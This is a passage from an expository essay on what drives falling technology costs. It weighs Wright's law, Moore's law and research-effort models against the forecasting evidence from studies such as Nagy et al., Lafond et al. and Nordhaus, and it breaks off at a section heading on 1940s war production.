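The industry-wide curve can keep its slope even when only part of a firm's experience transfers to new designs. Suppose half of a firm's usable experience carries over to each new design, and each design sells twice as many units as the last. After several generations, usable experience settles at about two thirds of cumulative production. Cost is then somewhat higher than with full transfer and jumps briefly whenever a new design enters production, but it falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative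 production. The slope would change, however, if new designs were more or less entangled than old ones. Solow's *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* adds another source of breaks in the curve by combining smooth improvement tied to investment with random innovations that suddenly reduce the labour required.

These arguments make an industry-wide version of Wright's law plausible, but Wright's aircraft data provide little direct support for it. The law is also likely to fail when growth stops. If every design sells the same number of units and half of the usable experience carries over to the next, usable experience levels off at twice the output of one design. Costs then stop falling from one design to the next, even though cumulative production keeps rising. An industry with flat sales could stay in the same paradigm for decades and leave much of the paradigm's headroom unused.

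## The view that progress follows research effort

Supporters of the research view argue that a technology improves because people work on improving it, and that production matters mainly because it pays for this work and informs the people who do it. Some technologies have improved quickly before anyone manufactured them, which suggests that research can drive progress without production. On this view, an industry with flat sales could still use up its paradigm's headroom, as long as somebody kept paying for research.

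### Progress before production

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that improved substantially before any company produced them commercially, including organic transistors, quantum-dot solar cells, quantum computers, resistive RAM (a kind of computer memory) and Josephson junctions (fast superconducting switches). Funk and Magee trace the improvements to three kinds of laboratory work: creating new materials, making features smaller and changing the manufacturing process.

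In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Funk reports that new materials brought most of the gains in organic transistors, quantum-dot displays and quantum computers, because they made better use of the physical effect on which each device depends. A solar cell, for instance, has to absorb light and carry the resulting charge to a contact. A material that does either better raises the cell's efficiency, even if the laboratory makes only a few cells. In Josephson junctions and resistive RAM, most of the gains came from shrinking the active parts.

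These cases are hard to explain with Wright's law. Laboratories make prototypes, so cumulative production isn't quite zero, but researchers usually change something from one prototype to the next, and few people would call that manufacturing experience. But the cases are consistent with the view that progress depends on calendar time, since years passed while the researchers worked.

They are also weak evidence of how often research drives progress. Funk and Magee chose technologies that were improving, and a technology that sets an efficiency record in a laboratory still has to become a cheap product that lasts for decades. Funk himself warns that few technologies based on new science have recently reached the market. Of 143 start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, he found only eight whose patents cited more than ten scientific papers, and six of those worked in biotechnology or bioelectronics.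 A paradigm's lifetime begins with its first practical use, so earlier research may determine how good the paradigm is at the start rather than how fast it improves afterwards.

A technology already in wide use can also improve without manufacturing, as software does. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the chess program Stockfish, which needed less and less computation to play at a given level between 2013 and 2024. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. People learn nothing from copying a program, so there is no obvious measure of experience for applying Wright's law to software, although developers can still learn from how people use it.

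### Research behind an apparent learning curve

Factories are a harder test for the research view because people there learn by making things and by doing research at the same time. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000), Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen tried to separate the two at a Fortune 500 specialty chemicals company. They fitted ordinary learning curves to 221 products, then used the company's cost and research records and accounts from its staff to find out why some products had become cheaper faster than others.

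The products whose costs fell most clearly with experience were ones the company had singled out for specific projects. Process research, the search for cheaper ways to make the same chemical, was the most important kind of project. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor guided this research.

Cumulative output still predicted costs, because products that had sold well in the past tended to have higher expected sales, which made savings on them more valuable. Suppose a research project costs $200,000 and cuts the cost of a chemical by $1 per kilogram. It is worth doing if the firm expects to sell another million kilograms, but not if it expects to sell 50,000. A firm that chooses projects this way will mostly cut the costs of its high-volume products. Its costs will then appear to follow Wright's law even if its workers have learned nothing from production.

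This evidence is unusually direct because it links savings to particular projects, so their cause doesn't have to be inferred from the shape of a curve. But it comes from one company, in an industry where chemists can do much of the work away from the production line. Aircraft assembly involves far more manual work, so practice probably matters more there.

An earlier study by Lieberman found that learning across 37 chemical products followed the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment, not calendar time. It also linked differences in the steepness of the learning curves to differences in research spending. Both findings fit the research view if firms do more research on products they expect to sell in large quantities, even though the first appears to favour production. Both also fit a mixture of research and practice.

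### The research equation

Economists often describe the effect of research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = c S^L A^(1−b)

A is the technology's efficiency, such as output per dollar, and dA/dt is how much that efficiency rises per year. (A had a different meaning in Basnet and Magee's model.) S is research input at a given moment, measured by the number of researchers or by spending adjusted for wages, and c is a constant.

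The exponent L accounts for crowding among researchers. If L is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress per year. If L is 0.5, doubling the number raises progress by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment. S^L is the effective research effort at that moment.

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage rate of progress:

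yearly rate = c S^L A^(−b)

If b is 1, the same team makes half the yearly percentage gain once efficiency has doubled. If b is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and a constant number of researchers can make the same yearly percentage gain forever.

If both L and b are 0, research has no effect and efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year, which is Moore's law. The calendar view is therefore a special case of the research equation, and the two sides disagree about whether L is zero.

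To find out how much progress a given amount of research brings, multiply both sides of the equation by A^(b−1):

A^(b−1) dA/dt = c S^L

The left side is the rate at which A^b/b changes. Adding up both sides over time, from a starting efficiency A₀, gives

A^b − A₀^b = b c E

where E is cumulative effective effort, the sum of S^L over all the years since the start. Once efficiency is far above its starting level, A₀^b becomes negligible, and

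A ≈ (b c E)^(1/b)

If unit cost is the inverse of efficiency, then

cost ∝ E^(−1/b)

This is Wright's law with research in place of production, and the exponent w is now 1/b.

McNerney and colleagues' random-search model, which explains Wright's law, leads to the same equation. In the model, cost falls on average by K × cost^(γd + 1) per attempt. Replacing cost with 1/A gives an efficiency gain of K × A^(1−γd) per attempt. This is the research equation with b equal to γd and each attempt counted as one unit of effective effort. A product therefore has a high b if its parts are tightly linked or if better versions of it are rare.

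When L is below 1, the research clock, unlike the production clock, depends on how work is spread over time. A solar panel adds one unit to cumulative production however many others are made that year, but a year of one person's research adds less to effective effort if many others are working at the same time. With L at 0.5, a hundred researchers working for one year produce 10 units of effective effort. Ten researchers working for ten years put in the same number of hours but produce about 32. A crash programme therefore uses up headroom faster but produces less effective effort for each year of a researcher's work.

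*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of L, the exponent on research input, that range from 0.10 to 0.56. Most are based on patents. With exponents in this range, a tenfold increase in research would multiply effective effort by between 1.3 and 3.6. The estimates may be too low, because errors in measuring research make its effect look weaker.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use an L of 1 as their benchmark. They measure research as spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so a less able researcher on a lower salary already counts for less. They also expect crowding to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows slowly. An L of 1 is therefore a reasonable value for a trend over decades but a poor one for a sudden increase in research.

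### Why steady progress needs growing research

If b is above zero, each gain in efficiency makes the next percentage gain harder. The yearly rate stays constant only if effective effort, S^L, grows as fast as A^b. In terms of growth rates, L times the growth of S must equal b times the growth of A, so

r = L/b = growth of A / growth of S

The returns parameter r is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort along a steady trend. If r is 0.5, research effort has to grow by 4% a year to sustain progress of 2% a year.

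If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. For example, if a technology with L = 1 and b = 2 were improving by 2% a year and the number of researchers stayed constant from then on, the rate would fall to 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75.

Steady growth in research, by contrast, eventually produces Moore's law, even though time itself contributes nothing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the ratio of growth rates is an exact measure of r only while progress is steady, and that progress might not be steady if AI systems sped up the research that improves them.

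Knowing r exactly is not enough to predict the effect of a sudden change in research effort. A technology with L = 1 and b = 2 has the same r as one with L = 0.5 and b = 1, but doubling research effort would immediately double the rate of progress in the first and raise it by only 41% in the second.

### Computer chips and the wider economy

Computer chips have one of the best long records of both research and results. In the journal version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues (2020) report that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the working paper, they estimated the number of researchers by adding up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by wages.

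By this measure, research effort grew by about 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014. Moore's doubling every two years amounts to continuous growth of about 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5.

The value of r depends on whose research counts. In the narrowest industry-wide measure, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, research grew only eightfold and r is about 7. A broader measure gives 26-fold growth and an r of 4.6. Research at Intel and AMD alone grew 352-fold, which would make r about 2.6. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its later growth is a poor measure of growth across the industry.

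For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measure efficiency by total factor productivity, the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. This productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year on average, while research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. They estimate b at 3.4, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3. The table shows their estimates of b, all with L at 1, and the corresponding r. The two crops have ranges because they made two estimates for each.

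| Case | b | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed American firms, three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| American economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Ideas for better chips have become harder to find only slowly relative to the progress made. The industry needs 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace, but chip density has grown more than a millionfold since 1971. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry could afford so much research because demand for better chips grew very quickly.

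The comparison between chips and corn also depends on units. Transistor width shrinks about half as fast, in percentage terms, as density grows, so measuring progress by width would halve r to about 2.5. Doubling a field's yield is also a much greater achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. The high r for chips therefore doesn't show that a dollar of research buys more in chipmaking than in farming.

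The choice of units matters less for a paradigm's lifetime, because it changes the measured headroom too. If chips have room for another hundredfold increase in density, which is the same as a tenfold reduction in width, that headroom would last about 13 years with research growing at its historical rate and about 22 years with research constant at its starting level. Growth in research matters much more when b is high. With b at 3.4 and progress starting at 1.5% a year, efficiency doubles in 46 years if research grows fast enough to sustain that rate, but in about 187 years if research stays constant. Neither calculation includes the slowdown near a limit that engineers see in S-curves plotted against spending.

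A supporter of calendar time could argue that chip research rose 18-fold while the pace of progress hardly changed, as one would expect if research had no effect. Supporters of the research view reply that chips became 18 times harder to improve over the same period. But Bloom and colleagues calculate b from the growth of research and the growth of density, which would give a value even if the two were unrelated. The calculation therefore can't show that the research view is right, only how large b must be if it is.

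The research view does at least explain why the extra research and the extra difficulty cancelled out so closely. In the research equation, when progress runs ahead of its long-run rate, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than research, and progress slows down. When progress falls below that rate, research grows faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up. Steady growth in research therefore leads to steady progress without requiring a coincidence. We would need a case in which research growth changed sharply to know whether this is what happened.

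### Research and production in one formula

Some energy economists avoid choosing between research and production by putting both in one formula, called a two-factor learning curve. Miketa and Schrattenholzer (2004), in *Experiments with a Methodology to Model the Role of R&D Expenditures*, apply one to solar and wind power:

cost = a × C^(−p) × K^(−q)

Here a is a constant, C is the total capacity installed to date and K is a stock of knowledge. The exponents p and q set how much cost falls when capacity or knowledge doubles while the other stays the same.

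Each year the knowledge stock loses 3% of its value and gains the research spending of two years earlier. The lag allows for the time research takes to produce results, and the loss allows for knowledge that people forget or that no longer applies. If all research stopped, the stock would halve in about 23 years.

Using data from 1971 to 1997, Miketa and Schrattenholzer tried to estimate how capacity and knowledge each affected costs, but got unstable results, probably because the two had grown together. They therefore assumed that costs fell 10% with each doubling of knowledge and estimated only the effect of capacity. Each doubling of capacity cut costs by an estimated 17.5% for solar power and 9.7% for wind. The formula accounted for 94% of the variation in solar costs and 80% in wind costs.

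The good fit is not evidence for the 10% figure. Suppose capacity grows by 30% a year, knowledge by 10% a year, and cost falls by 9% a year. Many pairs of exponents fit these figures exactly. Three of them are:

| p (capacity) | q (knowledge) | Fall in cost if knowledge alone doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 19% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 46% |

These three versions imply very different advice for a government deciding whether to pay for laboratories or solar panels, and past costs alone are not enough to choose between them. Miketa and Schrattenholzer use their estimates as starting values for a model of the electricity system and test how its results change with other values. This is reasonable, but the estimates shouldn't be treated as measurements of what research contributes.

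The results would also tilt towards production if the data on capacity were more precise than the data on research. If both matter and usually rise together, the estimated effect of the better-measured one tends to include part of the other's effect. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's chemical company, for example, could appear to have learned from production if a researcher had accurate output figures but only a rough total for research spending.

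### How to count research

The most serious practical objection to measuring a paradigm's life by research effort is that nobody knows exactly which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include artificial light, which has an excellent long price record. They gave up because work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they could not construct a research series that covered everything relevant. They published the cases where they trusted the data most, and these may not be typical of technology in general.

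Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, it can matter a great deal whether one counts researchers narrowly or broadly. For a chess program, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing software. If the narrow group grows from 5 people to 50 while the broad group doubles, then for the same progress, r is less than a third as large with the narrow count as with the broad one.

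A count of researchers leaves out the equipment they use. To include it, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* weights the growth of each input by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends 60% of its budget on staff, which grows by 5% a year, and 40% on computing, which grows by 30%, its research effort grows by 15% a year. Counting only the staff would make the estimate of r three times too high. Spending is also an imperfect measure, because a sudden increase can raise salaries without adding many researchers.

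Knowledge from outside an industry probably makes the industry's own research look more productive than it is. Suppose advances elsewhere, such as in optics or chemistry, made each unit of chip research 2% more productive every year. Effective research would then have grown by about 8.8% a year instead of 6.8%, so b would be about 0.25 instead of 0.2, and r would be 4 instead of 5. The contribution of outside knowledge could be much larger than this, and it is hard to measure.

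Erdil and colleagues report that comparing how well different measures of research fit the record of progress often doesn't show which measure is right. In many cases, no measure fits significantly better than assuming that L is zero and research does nothing. This is a real weakness in the evidence for the research view, but not much evidence against it, because where research has grown steadily, even perfect data could hardly distinguish it from the assumption of no effect.

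### Research that depends on expected sales

A deeper objection is that firms pay for research because they expect to sell things, so one could argue that sales are the real driver of lower costs and research is only one step in between. The evidence from the chemical company partly supports this. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that expected future output influenced both how much a research project could earn and which projects the company chose. Demand for chips probably drew in research in the same way.

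However, a product's future sales may not match its past production. A firm about to withdraw a product has little reason to make it more cheaply, no matter how many units it has already sold. A new product with good prospects can justify a large research budget before the first sale. If past production taught people how to cut costs, the old product would have the advantage.

The difference also matters for governments that buy a new technology to make it cheaper. Under Wright's law, an order for a million units lowers costs by the same amount whether or not more orders follow. If costs fall through research instead, a single large order may achieve little, because a firm that expects no further sales has little to gain from a better process. A credible promise to buy for ten years could lower costs sooner, even if the first deliveries were small. Governments can also pay for research directly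 when there is no market yet.

Sales and research are hard to separate in a mature industry because each helps the other grow. An industry that did research for years without producing anything would probably miss some of the most useful improvements, particularly those that depend on how a process behaves at full scale. Both points are consistent with the research view as long as a change in research, with production held constant, would still change the pace of progress.

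## Whether historical cost records can tell the views apart

One way to choose between calendar time, cumulative production and research effort is to test which best predicts the later costs of technologies. Researchers can compare time and production directly because they have many records of cost and production, but the large databases don't include research effort. Cumulative production has predicted costs slightly better than calendar time, but there are good reasons to doubt that such a small difference shows what drives progress.

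### Forecasting the past for 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues carried out the first large statistical comparison. They used records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies, beer and refined cane sugar. Each record covered 10 to 39 years and listed the unit cost or price and the number of units produced each year.

They tested Moore's law and Wright's law against four alternatives. One combines time and cumulative production, as Nordhaus (2011) does in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* to show how hard it is to separate learning from other kinds of progress.

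| Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Production in the current year and cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production |

Goddard's formula represents economies of scale. If cost falls only because bigger factories make each unit more cheaply, then it depends on how much the industry makes this year and not on past production.

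Nagy and colleagues compared the formulas by hindcasting, or testing a forecasting rule on past data. They took 1975, for example, as a starting point, fit each formula to the earlier data, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. Then they moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the process. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost and a forecast of half the true cost count as equally wrong.

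This gave 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each of the five formulas in the final comparison. Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, and the square root of their size grew roughly in a straight line:

√(size of error) = intercept + slope × years ahead

Each formula had its own intercept and slope. Both also varied by technology, with the same adjustments for every formula. This kept a formula from looking bad just because some technologies are hard to forecast.

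### A small lead for Wright's law

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The intercepts of the five formulas were between 0.16 and 0.19, and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. With an intercept of 0.175, a slope of 0.025 and logarithms to base 10, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.9 after twenty. The errors were quite large even for the first year, partly because each forecast started from the fitted trend line rather than the latest known cost.

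Some differences between the formulas were statistically significant. Goddard's formula was worse than all the others at short horizons. Errors grew faster for the formula based on Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen than for Wright's law, probably because that formula has an extra parameter to estimate. Errors also grew faster for Moore's law than for Wright's law, a difference on the boundary of significance at the 5% level.

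Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula before the final comparison. It fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecasting errors, a typical sign of overfitting.

The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. With an intercept of 0.175, the lowest and highest slopes among the laws give typical errors after twenty years of 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold, while those among technologies give 1.3-fold and 9-fold. Someone planning an investment would therefore learn much more about the likely error from knowing which technology it is than from choosing the better law. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

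Nagy and colleagues suggested that industries learn from experience as well as benefiting from scale, because Goddard's formula forecast poorly over short horizons. This inference seems weak, since Moore's law includes no learning and also beat Goddard's formula over those horizons. A simpler explanation is that annual production fluctuates with the business cycle, while the date and cumulative production rise much more smoothly. Cost forecasts based on annual production therefore change with every boom and slump.

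Wright's law also had an advantage because its forecasts used the actual production figures for the later years. Someone using it in 1975 would have had to guess how much the industry would make by 1985. Using the actual figures is a fair way to test whether cost follows production, but it overstates how useful the law is for predicting the cost on a given date.

### Why steady growth hides the difference

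Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why two such different laws can fit the same history. When cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = wg. The same step works in reverse, so Moore's law turns into Wright's law with

w = m/g

A technology that improved only with calendar time would therefore produce a perfect experience curve, as long as production grew steadily. Nagy and colleagues estimated w, m and g separately for each technology and found that w was close to m/g. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, although some of the records were noisy and did not fit the pattern well.

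Suppose an industry's output has grown by 20% a year for a long time (g = 0.20) while its unit cost has fallen by 6% a year (m = 0.06), both compounded continuously. Then w is 0.3. If output keeps growing at that rate for another ten years, cumulative production rises 7.4-fold and both laws predict that unit cost will fall to 55% of its starting level.

If output stays flat instead, the two laws predict different costs. When output has always grown at a rate g, cumulative production equals 1/g years of current output, which is five years' worth in this case. Ten more years at the same output bring the total to fifteen years' worth, three times the starting total. Cost then falls to 3^(−0.3), or about 72%, of its starting level under Wright's law, but still falls to 55% under Moore's law.

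The table adds Goddard's formula and a research law in which cost depends on cumulative research effort with the same exponent of 0.3. It assumes that research has also grown by 20% a year and that crowding doesn't reduce its effect.

| Law | Cost after ten years of further growth | Cost after ten years of flat output |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | 55% | 55% |
| Wright | 55% | 72% |
| Goddard | 55% | 100% |
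| Research, if research keeps growing | 55% | 55% |
| Research, if research also stays flat | Not applicable | 72% |

A pause in production could therefore help distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law, but it would be of little use for testing the research view unless someone also recorded research effort. If firms cut research growth along with production growth, costs would follow Wright's law even if experience had no effect.

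A single pause in production growth wouldn't be enough, either. After five years of flat output, the two laws' cost predictions differ by only about 10%, while a typical five-year forecast in the hindcasting test was wrong by about 23%. After ten years the gap is 31%, but the typical error is about 50%. Telling the laws apart would take a fair number of such pauses, or a case where production changed much more sharply.

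Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few technologies with non-exponential production to distinguish the two laws. They suspect that Moore's law would do significantly worse over longer periods, because progress in information technology has accelerated over many decades. But that wouldn't necessarily favour production over research, since growth in either could have accelerated too.

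Steady growth also explains why Nordhaus's combined formula forecast so badly. In the example, cost falls by 6% a year and cumulative production grows by 20% a year. An exponent of 0.3 with no time trend fits this perfectly, and so does an exponent of 1 with a time trend that raises cost by 14% a year. If production growth then slows to 10%, cost falls by 3% a year under the first version and rises by 4% a year under the second. When past growth was nearly steady, small errors in the data can determine which version fits best.

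### Why fluctuations in production don't help much

Real industries have booms and slumps, which might help separate the laws. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues calculated how much these fluctuations should help, then tested both laws on 51 products.

They worked with yearly changes in cost and experience instead of their levels. Two quantities that both trend over time can appear closely related even if neither affects the other, and a standard diagnostic gave warning of this problem in about half of the products. For Moore's law, they used the following formula for the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost:

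K_M² × (h + h²/n)

Here h is the number of years ahead, n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K_M is the typical size of the random yearly shocks to cost. Inside the brackets, h is the error from future shocks, and h²/n is the error from misestimating the trend, which accumulates because the forecaster applies the same wrong trend every year. With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the two terms are 10 and 20, so most of the expected error comes from estimating the trend with so little data.

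For Wright's law the formula is

K_W² × (h + (h²/n) × g_f² / (g_p² + v))

K_W is the typical shock under Wright's law, g_p is the average past growth of experience, g_f is its average future growth, and v is the variance of its past growth. If experience grew steadily and keeps growing at the same rate, v is zero and g_f equals g_p, so the fraction is 1 and the formula is the same as for Moore's law.

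Wright's law can therefore do better only if the growth of experience varies. If the standard deviation of that growth had equalled its average, the fraction would be one half. In the ten-year example, the sum in brackets would fall from 30 to 20, and the typical error would fall by about 18%. Variation makes the estimate of w more precise because it shows how cost responds to both fast and slow growth in experience. These results assume that Wright's law is true.

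Experience rarely varies this much because adding up past output smooths out the fluctuations. In the earlier example, an industry's output grows by 20% a year and its cumulative total equals five years of output. That total grows by about 22% in a normal year, and still grows by about 11% if a slump halves the year's output. With w at 0.3, cost should fall by 3% in the slump year instead of 6%, a difference that would be easy to miss among ordinary price movements.

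Lafond, Bailey and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the smoothing:

variance of growth in experience ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly equal to its argument when the argument is small, so it is about 0.1 when g is 0.2. The standard deviation of growth in experience is then about a third of that of growth in production, so swings of 20% in production growth become swings of about 6% in experience growth.

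The test results fit this explanation. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, and Wright's law was only slightly better overall. Its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. For solar panels, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts, a continuous fall in cost of about 12% a year, if production kept growing as before. As in the earlier test, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues treated future production as known in their hindcasts.

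Their estimates for individual products also allow a more direct check. If Wright's law were true and Moore's law were not, Wright's law should fit clearly better for products whose experience grew most unevenly. The table shows the five products with the most uneven growth. All figures are standard deviations of yearly changes in logarithms, so 0.10 corresponds to roughly 10%.

| Product | Variation in growth of experience | Unexplained change in cost, Moore | Unexplained change in cost, Wright |
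|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.63 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.34 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.21 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.097 |

Titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, fits Wright's law much better than Moore's law, magnesium fits both about equally well, and the other three products fit Moore's law better. Five products are too few to settle the question, and the laser diode record covers only 12 years. Still, an effect of production should have been easiest to detect in these cases, and there is no consistent sign of one.

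### A test that strongly favoured production

An earlier study, Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007), reached a very different result. Alberth tested Wright's law on 12 technologies, including solar panels, Brazilian ethanol, gas turbines and memory chips. He measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production rather than years. One doubling typically took two to six years.

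The forecasts were about as likely to be too high as too low, even after six doublings. But costs were higher on average than Wright's law predicted, because the errors balanced on a logarithmic scale rather than in dollars. If a forecast is $100 and the true cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200, the average cost is $125.

The 2007 version does not compare Wright's law with a time trend. According to Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, the 2008 journal version does, and it found Wright's law "vastly superior". They found a much smaller difference themselves, and attribute this to the steady growth of experience in most of their products.

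Alberth's result may deserve less weight because his sample was small, he began forecasting with as few as two data points, and only four technologies had records long enough for a forecast six doublings ahead. A few fast-growing technologies could have had a large influence. He deliberately chose technologies that were still growing. If Wright's law holds and their growth rates changed substantially, a time trend would forecast poorly, so his result could still be real evidence for production in those cases.

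The three tests also use overlapping data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues took most of their data from the database that Nagy and colleagues built, which includes several of the records that Alberth used. The similar results of the two larger tests are therefore not independent confirmations, and the disagreement with Alberth is probably due partly to differences in method and sample.

### When falling costs raise production

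Production and time rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A second difficulty is that lower costs can increase production, because people buy more when prices fall. An experience curve would then partly show the effect of cost on production rather than the reverse.

Nordhaus analyses this with a simple model. Cost falls for two reasons: learning, and what he calls exogenous technological change, meaning every source of savings other than learning. This includes research, economies of scale and knowledge from other industries. If p is the yearly fall in cost, u the part due to these other sources, w the true learning exponent and g the growth of production, then

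p = u + wg

Production grows because demand rises anyway, at a rate z, and because lower prices attract buyers. Prices fall as fast as costs in the model. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%:

g = εp + z

A researcher who fits an experience curve to this industry finds an exponent equal to p/g. Solving the two equations gives

measured exponent = (u + wz) / (εu + z)

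Suppose other sources of progress reduce cost by 1% a year, demand would grow by 4% a year anyway, and the elasticity is 1. With no learning, cost falls by 1% a year and production grows by 5% a year, so the measured exponent is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. This looks like an experience curve with a saving of 13% per doubling, even though producing more would not reduce cost.

If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4. A government using the measured exponent would expect cost to fall by 24% if it doubled cumulative production early, but the extra production would reduce cost by only 16%. The measured exponent is too high whenever some progress comes from sources other than production and the elasticity multiplied by the true exponent is less than 1, which Nordhaus expects is usually the case.

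The bias would arise even if buyers didn't respond to prices. In the example without learning, the measured exponent would then be 0.25 instead of 0.2, because cost and production had separate trends. If instead demand grows only because prices fall, so that z is zero, the measured exponent without learning is 1/ε. An elasticity of 3 gives an exponent of one third, the same as Wright found for aeroplanes.

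This affects the hindcasting tests too, because they supplied Wright's law with the actual production of later years. If an unexpected invention made a product much cheaper, its sales would probably rise. High sales in the later data would then indicate that cost had fallen, even if production had no influence on cost. This would help Wright's law only slightly over a year or two, since one year's extra sales hardly change the cumulative total, but it would help more over longer periods, where its lead was clearest. The lead is small enough that this could explain it, though nobody has shown that it does.

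### How unstable the estimates are

Nordhaus also looked for these problems in data on American business from 1948 to 2007. With learning as the only cause of progress, he estimated an exponent of 0.28. When he added a time trend, the estimate rose to 2.15. For the higher estimate to fit the data, costs would have had to rise by about 7% a year without learning, which is hard to believe. Adding a reasonable second cause changes the estimate so much that it isn't a reliable measure of learning.

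He found similar problems in 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four industries had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible, and most had higher ones. Adding a time trend produced estimates that were almost uncorrelated with the original ones, with a correlation of 0.009.

Milk is an extreme example in the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues. Its performance measure improved by about 2% a year, while experience, measured as cumulative production, grew by only 0.7% a year. The estimated exponent is 2.6, equivalent to a saving of 83% each time cumulative production doubles, which would take about a century at 0.7% a year. Most of the improvement probably came from something other than experience.

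The formula w = m/g predicts this pattern if many industries share in outside progress. An industry that grows slowly has a small g, so even modest progress gives it a very high exponent. Fast-growing industries tend to have lower exponents because their g is larger. The estimates can't show how much of the progress in any one industry came from outside, but they suggest that cumulative production explains progress poorly in slow-growing industries.

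Thompson reaches a related conclusion about firms. He accepts that the link between unit cost and cumulative production is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there isn't enough direct evidence that organisational learning causes it. Some of the savings Wright described could equally be ordinary economies of scale. When production grows at a steady rate, annual and cumulative production rise at the same rate, so the two explanations are hard to separate using a cost record.

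### What the records leave out

Nearly all these tests measure progress by the cost or price of a unit, with a few exceptions such as milk. That makes it possible to compare beer with transistors, but it misses improvements in quality. Alberth's record for gas-fired power plants shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Manufacturers often used technical progress to make plants more efficient instead of cheaper to build, so the record gives the cost of the electricity a plant produced, converted from the plant's price. Few of the other records have been adjusted as carefully.

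Most of the technologies also succeeded. Alberth notes that all of his had "reached some level of success", and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues began with technologies that had improved significantly. They also left out electric ranges because production hadn't grown, and their method of estimating output before a record begins requires growth. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed a case that could have helped separate the laws.

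Selection of this kind makes both laws look more accurate than they are. A product whose cost didn't fall as the industry made more of it would count against Wright's law, and one whose cost stopped falling for twenty years would count against Moore's. Such products exist. In a review of electricity generation, Samadi finds that experience curves work remarkably well for some small modular technologies but don't seem useful for large and highly complex ones.

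The lack of research data is a more serious obstacle to telling the views apart. Smaller studies that include research differ on how much it matters. Jamasb (2007) finds that research generally reduces the cost of energy technologies more than production experience does, and that simple experience curves overstate learning, particularly for newer technologies. Alberth cites work by Papineau in which the estimated effect of research on wind and solar costs was "disappointing". Because research and production usually grow together, and research may take years to affect costs, neither result is strong evidence about technology in general.

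Finally, the records contain very little information about how paradigms end. Most cover less than four decades, and some follow a function across more than one paradigm. For instance, a transistor in a modern chip still counts as a transistor, even though some historians treat discrete transistors and integrated circuits as separate paradigms. Alberth also avoided mature technologies, partly because costs may stop falling when growth slows.

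More records of the same kind would probably add little, because most successful industries grow fairly steadily and their sales depend partly on their prices. A better test requires production to change sharply for reasons unrelated to cost, as it did when the United States began ordering enormous quantities of weapons in the 1940s.

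## What American war production in the 1940s shows

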